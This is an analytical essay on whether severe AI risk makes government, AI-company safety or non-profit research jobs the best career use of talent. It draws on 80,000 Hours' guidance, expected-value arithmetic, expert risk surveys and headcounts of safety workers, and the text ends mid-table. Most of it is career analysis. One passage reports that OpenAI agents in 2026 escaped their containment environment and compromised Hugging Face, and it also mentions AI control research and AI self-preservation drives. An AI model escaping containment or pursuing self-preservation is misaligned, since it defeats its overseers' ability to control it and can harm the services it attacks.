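# Whether Severe AI Risk Makes Government or AI Company Safety Jobs the Best Use of Talent

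## The career argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers, officials and company executives think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. People might lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own, terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, or a small group might use it to seize power. Since about 2016, career advisers have told people who share this worry to work on the problem directly. They mostly recommend jobs in government, on the safety teams of the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known), and at non-profits and universities that study AI safety. The most prominent adviser is 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit named after the number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of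 money or time.

### The argument

The advice rests on an argument with four premises. Advisers usually leave the last of them unspoken.

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. This is a claim of fact, and estimates of the risk test it.
2. One more person's work can lower the chance of that catastrophe. This is also a claim of fact, but the size of the risk does not settle it. It depends on how much extra effort achieves, and on whether someone equally good would have done the work anyway, which is where evidence about hiring comes in.
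3. Some roles lower the chance more than others, and the best of them are in government, company safety teams and outside research. This is a claim of fact too. Testing it means looking at what people in each kind of role have managed to change, and then at forecasts of when the technology will arrive, since a job that pays off in ten years is worth little if AI transforms the world in four.
4. A capable person should take the job in which they would do the most good. This is a claim about values. No evidence settles it, and it returns when one person compares real offers.
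5. Therefore a capable person should take one of those roles.

Even with the fourth premise, the conclusion also requires that lowering AI risk do more good than, say, preventing malaria. That comparison involves values as well as facts, and much depends on how heavily a person weighs the interests of people who do not exist yet. 80,000 Hours states that its goal is to do the most good for others over the long term, without favouring any cause in advance. Someone who thinks their career should first serve their family or today's poor can accept all the factual premises and still turn down the job without making a mistake in reasoning.

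The conclusion is also stronger than what the advisers endorse. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours wrote that work on AI now accounts for most of the top options for a high-impact career, but that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. Personal fit, meaning how well someone would do in a role compared with others who might hold it, can matter more than where the role ranks.

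Work in these roles can raise the chance of catastrophe as well as lower it. 80,000 Hours includes a warning about doing harm in its advice on all three kinds of work, so checking the second premise means asking whether the work helps or harms, as well as how large its effect is.

### What people in these jobs do

A government role can mean advising a politician, writing rules in a ministry or agency, or testing models at a government AI institute such as the UK AI Security Institute. An adviser to a member of the US Congress might spend a week reading a draft bill, hearing from the companies and campaigners who want it changed, and summarizing the dispute in two pages before a hearing. An agency official typically starts with a law that legislators have already passed and works out what a company must report, by when, and who checks it. A tester's job is closer to laboratory work. They might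 try to find out whether a new model would help a novice break into a computer network, then explain the result to officials who have never trained a model.

80,000 Hours argues in *AI policy in the US government* that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, and that people already in government can act when a political opening appears. It also lists long hours, low job security and high turnover as drawbacks, and notes that many posts depend on which party holds power. Most federal roles require US citizenship.

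A safety researcher at an AI company does much the same day-to-day work as any other machine learning engineer. 80,000 Hours' guide to *AI safety technical research* describes the empirical side of the field as mostly programming, in which a researcher thinks of a way a model might behave dangerously, builds and runs a test for it, and tries out a remedy. Research leads propose projects and manage and direct a team, while contributors carry out the research. Companies also employ security staff to stop outsiders from stealing models, and governance staff to help write the company's rules on what it must do before a release. 80,000 Hours thinks these jobs are much more likely to be beneficial than other jobs at the same companies, many of which exist to make AI more capable.

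Safety research outside AI companies overlaps heavily with research inside them, and differs mostly in who employs the researchers and which models they can access. Researchers at the non-profit METR measure what AI systems can do on their own. Redwood Research, also a non-profit, works on "control", which means keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it turns out to be unsafe. Theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or looking for properties that a safe algorithm should have. Most contributor jobs in theoretical research are probably in universities, where professors also teach and supervise students.

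The three kinds of work overlap. A tester at a government institute does technical research, and METR's measurements inform policy. They also do not cover everything advisers recommend. The guide *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* lists six categories of governance work alone, including lobbying, third-party auditing and international coordination.

### Career capital, transformative AI and timelines

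Career capital is whatever a person builds up now that raises their impact later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and savings. Jess Whittlestone, for example, studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Whittlestone's work at the Behavioural Insights Team did not address AI risk directly, but it built the policy skills that the later job needed. 80,000 Hours thinks such years are usually worthwhile, because a few jobs have far more impact than the rest and career capital is one of the main ways to get them. But building career capital takes time, and that delay matters more the sooner powerful AI arrives.

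Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. A system that doubled the pace of technological progress would qualify, but a chatbot that saved every office worker an hour a week would not. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where Holden Karnofsky defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Readers kept taking it to mean something much smaller, so Luke Muehlhauser clarified it in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019). He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and showed that they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

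80,000 Hours more often writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so it could arrive some years after AGI if firms and governments were slow to put AGI to use.

A person's timelines are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. Someone might give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 35% chance between 2030 and 2040, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. A career plan that assumes AI will transform the world in 2030 ignores the 75% chance this person gives to it arriving after 2030 or not at all.

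### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and its early guidance on addressing them leaned towards technical research. Its archive includes an AI safety syllabus from August 2016, a review of machine learning PhDs from 2017, and a guide for engineers from November 2018 by Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain. By 2019 the organisation was also arguing, in *Working in US AI policy*, that a significant number of people should build expertise in that field. But in November 2021 its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, still wrote in *AI Safety researcher career review* that safety research might be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only about 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risk from AI.

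In August 2024, 80,000 Hours announced in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* that AI governance and policy had swapped places with technical research in its ranking and now stood first. It gave nine reasons. Some concerned the state of the field: governance was less developed than technical research, the number of jobs was rising fast, and governments seemed more willing to act than a few years before. Others concerned the risk itself. Misuse of AI, or a dictatorship that AI made permanent, would remain dangerous even if researchers learned to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A technical fix also does little good unless something ensures that every company uses it.

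The need to make every company use a technical fix is probably the most durable of the nine reasons. It does not depend on who holds office, whereas governments' willingness to act can fade within an election cycle. The weakest reason is that many people with technical track records were choosing governance. Some of them were presumably reading the same advisers, so their choices are not independent evidence. 80,000 Hours rated governance only slightly above technical research, and said technical research would still easily be many people's best option.

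The next change was to the organisation's own work more than to its ranking. On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that there was a limited time to have influence before laws and norms were settled. The organisation has since changed the date to "within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It kept its older material online but said it would do little or no research into careers in other causes.

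A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis of causes finished. Arden Koehler replied for the organisation that people and institutions have always had to aim at some intermediate goal to do good. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because an adviser that stops studying the alternatives is less likely to notice if one of them becomes a higher priority than AI. 80,000 Hours conceded that it was "taking a bet" and pointed readers with other priorities to groups such as Probably Good.

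By 2026 the advice had widened again, this time to cover more types of job. Todd's book *80,000 Hours* came out in May with new chapters on AI risks and on the skills that AI will make more valuable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that month, Todd said that people who hear "AI risk" too easily think only of technical researchers. The organisations that 80,000 Hours surveys also report shortages in operations, which covers management, hiring, accounting and finding offices, and Todd named communications and policy as further gaps. Todd thinks people can move into such work within months, but admits that many of the jobs draw a lot of applicants per place. Todd suggested that people who stay in their current jobs could donate, explain the issues to others and build political support for a pause in AI development.

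The organisation's more recent list of *Top career paths* goes further in the same direction. It marks six paths as a "key bottleneck": recruiting and training people for AI safety, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations, and technical governance, which applies technical expertise to policy. Technical safety research and AI policy in the US government are on the list without that mark. The advisers' current answer is therefore broader than "government or a company safety team".

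### Who gives the advice and who pays for it

80,000 Hours seems to reach far more people than any other adviser in this field. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, its job board lists about 5,000 roles a year, and its advisers hold around 1,400 one-to-one calls a year. It also sends lists of candidates to employers. BlueDot brings people into the field through introductory courses, and student groups at universities such as Harvard recruit undergraduates.

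By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations, according to *Our donors*, and more than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also pays for projects that train and recruit AI safety workers, and it coined the term "transformative AI". Because of these ties, agreement among 80,000 Hours, the recruiters and Coefficient Giving that AI risk deserves more workers is weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be. The ties do not make them wrong, and 80,000 Hours reports taking no corporate donations in exchange for promotion.

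A more practical bias comes from whom the advisers know. An older forum post, *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research*, pointed out that advisers will rarely miss a job at an effective altruist organisation but never hear of many good jobs elsewhere. Someone with experience in a national standards body or an insurance regulator may know of useful jobs that no job board in this field lists.

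## How the size of the risk bears on the value of one more worker

The good that a career does by helping to prevent a catastrophe is the loss at stake multiplied by the reduction in its probability that the person causes:

value of a career = L × Δp

L is how bad the catastrophe would be, measured in deaths or whatever else someone cares about. Δp is the probability of the catastrophe if the person does not take the job, minus its probability if they do. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and one researcher lowers its probability from 10% to 9.999%. Then Δp is 1 in 100,000, and the career saves 80,000 lives in expectation, that is, averaged over all possible outcomes. If the work makes a catastrophe more likely, Δp is negative and the career does harm.

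The severity of a risk depends on L and the current probability of the catastrophe, but not on Δp, so a risk can be enormous even when a newcomer can't do anything useful about it. If AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone and no amount of work could change that, an AI safety career would not help prevent the catastrophe.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe Δp, because that would require comparing the same century with and without the person in the job. In *A framework for comparing global problems*, 80,000 Hours instead uses scale, neglectedness, solvability (its word for tractability) and personal fit as a rough guide to what one additional person could achieve. Todd summarizes the idea in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, writing that an extra person makes the most difference on problems that are big, solvable and neglected.

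Leaving personal fit aside, the other three multiply together:

- Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker increases the effort.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra worker. People usually state tractability for a doubling of effort because a 1% increase is hard to picture. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources spent on a problem might solve 10% to 100% of it where progress is easy, and only another 1% where progress is slow. Neglectedness is easier to estimate. One more person adds 10% to a field of ten and 0.1% to a field of a thousand.

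Small differences in each factor compound quickly. In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored problems on a scale where two points meant a factor of ten, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI risk scored as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. A tenfold error in each of the three factors, all in the same direction, would erase that lead.

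### A worked example

Suppose that every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. Such logarithmic returns are a common default assumption for research because people tend to try the most promising ideas first. If n is the number of workers, the risk they remove is k × ln(n) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and k sets how much risk each doubling removes. The next worker then removes about k/n.

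Suppose there are 1,100 workers and doubling them would cut the risk by one percentage point. Then k × ln(2) = 0.01, so k is about 0.0144, and the next worker cuts the risk by 0.0144/1,100, or about 1 in 76,000. With 3,000 workers and the same k, the next worker cuts it by about 1 in 208,000. The catastrophe is as likely and as bad in both cases, but a worker joining the larger field does a little over a third as much good.

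All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured what doubling the AI safety workforce would do, and one percentage point is a round number that makes the sums easy. It amounts to a tenth of the problem if the total risk is 10%. The other inputs matter at least as much as the headcount:

| Risk of catastrophe | Share of it removed by doubling the workforce | Workers already there | Chance that the next worker prevents it |
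| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1,100 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 | 1 in 208,000 |
| 2% | 10% | 1,100 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,100 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 0.12% | 10% | 1,100 | 1 in 6.4 million |

Tractability is probably the least certain estimate. People have at least surveyed experts about the size of the risk, but the share of it that doubling the effort would remove is close to a pure guess. Lowering that share from 10% to 1% reduces the value of one more worker as much as a tenfold cut in the risk itself would.

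The logarithmic curve is also only a default assumption. A young field can have increasing returns for a while, for instance if an experiment needs four researchers and the field has only three. The formula k/n gives the value of an average newcomer, but the person reading the advice might be much better or worse than average.

### Severity can rank causes but not AI jobs

The size of the risk matters a great deal to someone choosing between AI risk and another cause. If they raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, and still think that doubling the workforce would remove a tenth of it, they should value AI work ten times as highly as before, while their estimate of what malaria work achieves stays the same.

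Changing the size of the catastrophe does not change how AI jobs rank against each other. Suppose a government job would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000 and a company job would lower it by 1 in 100,000. The government job is twice as good whether the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people or 800 million, because the death toll multiplies the value of both jobs equally. If each job removes a fixed share of the risk, the probability of catastrophe cancels out of the comparison too. Someone who concludes from a 20% risk that they should join Anthropic therefore still needs to compare how much each job would reduce that risk.

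People who agree that the danger is serious hold very different jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, as saying in 2023 that there was a 20% chance AI would turn out catastrophic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic as its head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

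An important exception is that beliefs about how severe the risk is are often correlated with beliefs about what works. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought talk of catastrophe was overstated, and wanted AGI fairly soon. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

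A view about whether people can control AI does affect which job is better. Someone who thinks alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is moderately hard might guess that a company research job removes 1 in 50,000 of risk and a policy job 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks alignment is close to impossible in the time available might cut the first figure to 1 in a million and leave the second alone, so that the policy job removes more risk. The belief about alignment is the reason for this change, though it can look as if the reason is the higher risk of catastrophe that this person will probably also report.

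*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction requires all the relevant companies and governments to halt the race together. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Research that makes the next model slightly better behaved has little appeal for people who share these views.

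Even so, wanting a slowdown is not automatically a reason to take a job outside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. A slowdown would also be hard to achieve. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration has largely resisted binding AI regulation and sees a slowdown as a threat in itself.

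The cancellation also fails if two jobs address different catastrophes. A person who thinks engineered pandemics are much more likely than loss of control has a reason to prefer a biosecurity post to an alignment post. That person is comparing two risks and can't do so with a single figure for "AI risk."

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most widely cited estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The journal article appeared in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers that a standing panel gave in May and June 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average forecast on Metaculus,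 a website where users predict future events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, asked researchers to name their biggest worry instead of estimating probabilities.

| Source | Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
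| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, a random subset of the sample | October 2023 | Probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | Probability by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
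| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Metaculus users | March 2026 | Probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, of which about 3 points from AI |
| MIT | 272 AI experts | 2026 | Probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

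The MIT result is probably the least relevant to extinction, though it looks the most alarming. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* defines an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A bad run of cybercrime could reach the financial threshold. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025.

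The value formula also gives wrong results when its probability and death toll refer to different outcomes. The 5% from the 2023 survey covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and people might survive disempowerment, so multiplying 5% by 8 billion deaths overstates the expected toll. The panel's 2% and 10% are estimates for a loss of at least 800 million lives.

The gap between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey shows that a minority gave very high numbers. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

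The 3% figure from O'Donovan and colleagues is consistent with all of this, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. A separate category, alignment and control, accounted for another 4% of answers. But the survey does show that existential risk is far from the main concern of people who work on AI, which a newcomer who mostly talks to safety researchers could easily miss.

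Some insiders give much higher estimates. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% for extinction with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. At the other end, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models, but those models learned from human writing on the subject, so their answers add little independent evidence.

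### Selection effects and deference

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median attendee at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI at 40–60% before anyone had spoken. The median researcher in 2023 said 5%. The questions differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but self-selection among attendees probably explains much of the gap. This self-selection matters for career choices because people tend to first encounter the field at events like this one.

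The large survey might have the same problem, since only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Katja Grace, who led it, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that worried people did not raise the median by volunteering in large numbers, but it is little evidence that the median is right, because people who have barely thought about a question have no special insight into the answer.

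Forecasters with strong track records are more sceptical than subject experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to reduce disagreement among 22 people. The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with proven records on other questions, gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

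Past accuracy has not so far shown whom to trust. A larger tournament in 2022 also found the two camps furthest apart on AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. General temperament, and not just evidence about AI, may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

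Field found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Exposure to the arguments may raise concern, as Field concludes, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. Field's sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

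Some deference to others is unavoidable, because hardly anyone can check all of the arguments. But it is a mistake to judge a view by how many people hold it, because people who formed their views from the same few essays are no more independent of one another than advisers who share a funder. A newcomer can guard against this by writing down an estimate before asking for anyone else's, then checking whether it has changed because of an argument or because of social influence.

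### The case against a severe risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make what is probably the best-developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be transformative over decades, as electricity was. They distinguish what a model can do in a laboratory from what people use it for. Firms, laws and habits change slowly, they argue, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to notice problems and respond.

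Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that safety depends on solving alignment. They argue that engineers already control unreliable systems with audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, and that a very intelligent system has no power over the world until people give it some. For the remaining dangers, they recommend resilience, such as better defences against hackers and pathogens. They warn that confining AI to a few approved companies to prevent catastrophe would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if the restriction failed.

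The main reply is that AI companies can use a new model for AI research as soon as it exists, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automating this research could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. A dangerous system also does not necessarily need anyone to give it power. Axios reports that in 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI then paused part of its development, which is how safety engineering normally works. The disagreement is over whether people will keep catching such failures in time as the systems improve, and one contained incident cannot settle that.

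David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, reviews well-known estimates of existential risk in the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* and argues that the reasons offered do not support figures that high. AI Impacts acknowledges that surveys could also overstate the risk, because people unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something more like 0.01%, which is 500 times smaller. But Metaculus users make probability forecasts regularly, and their average still attributes about 3 percentage points of extinction risk to AI.

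Thorstad's other, more surprising argument, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is that high risk in every century makes the expected future short, which shrinks the loss from extinction. This challenges the common view that extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent an immensely long future. Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r, which at a 20% risk per century is the value of only four centuries. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds exactly f × v, whatever r is, so even removing all of it adds only the value of one century.

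Those who still think the long-term future matters most reply that if humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The formula would then no longer apply, but their conclusion depends on a prediction about many centuries that nobody can test. A simpler reply is that a catastrophe this century would kill people alive today, and preventing that is worth a lot even if the distant future counts for nothing.

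Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports other critics' complaint that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea, and that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI does now, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The first point is weak against the 2023 survey, in which half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction came up. The second is stronger, since someone who works on future risks is not working on present harms. But the work can overlap, because an official who makes companies report serious failures would collect evidence about both.

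Advocates of work on global poverty or disease have a stronger argument than any of these, which is that they can measure what they achieve. This argument holds even if AI is dangerous. A malaria programme can compare death rates in villages with and without bed nets, and drop what does not work. Nobody can check afterwards whether an AI safety career lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 76,000 or raised it.

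### Whether a small probability of a vast loss should decide a career

On most of the estimates above, the chance of an AI catastrophe is a few percent, which is not especially small, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. But the chance that one particular worker prevents the catastrophe is tiny. A career that cuts the risk by 1 in 76,000 will almost certainly not change whether it happens.

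A worker's contribution being small is not by itself a reason to ignore it. If 1,100 new workers would together cut the risk by one percentage point, each contributes 1 in 110,000 on average. If all 1,100 disregarded chances this small, none would do the work, and with 8 billion lives at stake, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. Similarly, one person's vote or work on aviation safety is rarely decisive, but the total matters.

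The reasoning fails when no evidence supports the probability. If someone counts 10 quadrillion possible future people as the loss, a career with a one in a trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives, but no evidence could distinguish that chance from zero. Arguments of this kind always favor whichever job is said to prevent the largest loss, so they cannot be a sound way to choose one.

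One way to check a particular decision is to count only people alive today and compare the job with a measurable alternative. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, someone who gives away $25,000 a year for 30 years saves about 150 lives. An AI safety worker compares with that donor as follows, again with illustrative assumptions about tractability and headcount:

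| Estimate of the risk | Lives at stake | Share removed by doubling | Workers already there | Lives saved in expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (expert panel, rapid progress) | 800 million | 10% | 1,100 | 10,500 |
| 10% (expert panel, rapid progress) | 800 million | 1% | 3,000 | 385 |
| 2% (expert panel, slow progress) | 800 million | 1% | 3,000 | 77 |
| 0.12% (sceptical forecasters) | 8 billion | 1% | 3,000 | 46 |

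If AI progress is rapid, the AI job beats the donor even with pessimistic guesses about tractability and a crowded field. It loses in the last two rows, and only a more hopeful view of tractability or a concern for future generations could change that. In the panel's slow scenario, AI remains just a capable assistant to human workers until 2030, which was already hard to reconcile with the mathematics results OpenAI published in October 2026. Even so, a lead of 385 to 150 is thin. It would vanish if most of what the worker did would have happened anyway, or if the work had a substantial chance of backfiring.

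Some people will still prefer the donor's 150 lives because they want to be confident that they helped someone. That preference is a matter of values, and a better estimate of AI risk would not settle it.

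## Where workers are short and what replaceability changes

The 1,100 workers in the calculations so far come from a count that Stephen McAleese published in September 2025. McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on everything else, such as policy, advocacy and forecasting. For 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 and 100 respectively.

McAleese made the count by searching for organisations with Google and its Gemini Deep Research tool, visiting their websites, and estimating the number of full-time equivalents at each, so two half-time workers count as one. The lists have 70 technical organisations and 45 others. The largest entries, at 50 people each, are the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office.

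The fivefold rise in non-technical work probably overstates the growth. Nearly 300 of the 489 people on that list work at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Those organisations have hired since then, but McAleese also seems to have searched more widely the second time.

The more common objection is that the total is too low. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations known for AI safety, and so had missed researchers doing the same work in university departments and Chinese institutes, or under the label "responsible AI". McAleese agreed. McAleese also overcounted in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese credited with 25 workers, guessed that only about a quarter of them dealt with transformative AI.

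Conference papers suggest that the undercount is the larger error. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of AI safety papers accepted at the machine learning and ethics conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Most such papers have several authors, so 600 full-time researchers could hardly have written them all. Many of these researchers presumably spend only part of their time on safety, though, and some may not consider catastrophic risks at all.

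Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a newer estimate of safety staff at the AI companies alone. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's count included about 105 people at the first three and none at xAI. Replacing McAleese's number with Olson's would raise the total to just under 1,400, but nobody has published Olson's definition of a safety role, which might include content moderators.

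Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in AI safety and reported that nobody had published a reliable headcount for 2026 (*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2026). The true figure could plausibly be two or three thousand, so the earlier calculations that assumed 3,000 workers may be more accurate than those that assumed 1,100.

### What employers struggle to find

A headcount gives no clue about where another person would be most useful. Employers' accounts of their own hiring come closer.

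*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey of 38 people in charge of AI safety organisations, which Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours. The respondents had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. They thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Several also said that, outside technical research, someone with one to three years in a relevant skill could learn enough about AI safety from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Barnes does not report how many respondents named each profile, so readers can't tell whether five of them or 25 mentioned a given shortage.

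The evidence on technical research is less encouraging. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Teichman concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they trust a recommendation from a colleague they know more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

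Teichman also found that AI companies hire their own engineers for many of the jobs that involve putting safety methods into products, because those engineers already know the systems. In policy, the main gap was government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and interviewees thought people learn most of this on the job.

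These are impressions from a small sample. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews concerned governance. Grants for training people also fund MATS, which gives it a reason to report shortages. But the main finding is easier to believe because it is awkward for a training programme. It implies that more junior researchers will not do much good without more people to supervise them.

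Beth Barnes, who founded METR, gave a similar account to Business Insider. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of that interview, Barnes wanted a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but could not find the people. METR had 35 staff at the time and was offering up to $503,000 a year. McAleese had put the number of staff at 31 a year earlier, so METR seems to have grown slowly.

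Other shortages are largely outside research. Zurek found that operations jobs were among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Employers want experienced people who are committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their concern about AI. Grantmakers are also scarce. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide, who together give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They pass over promising projects because they lack the time to assess them.

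### Three years of job postings

Job postings provide a larger sample than any of these surveys. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. 80,000 Hours labels each posting with the main skills it requires. Across the whole set, 43% asked for research, 24% for policy, 21% for software engineering and 19% for information security. The mix varies a lot by employer, and one posting can ask for several skills:

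| Employer | Postings | Skills most often requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
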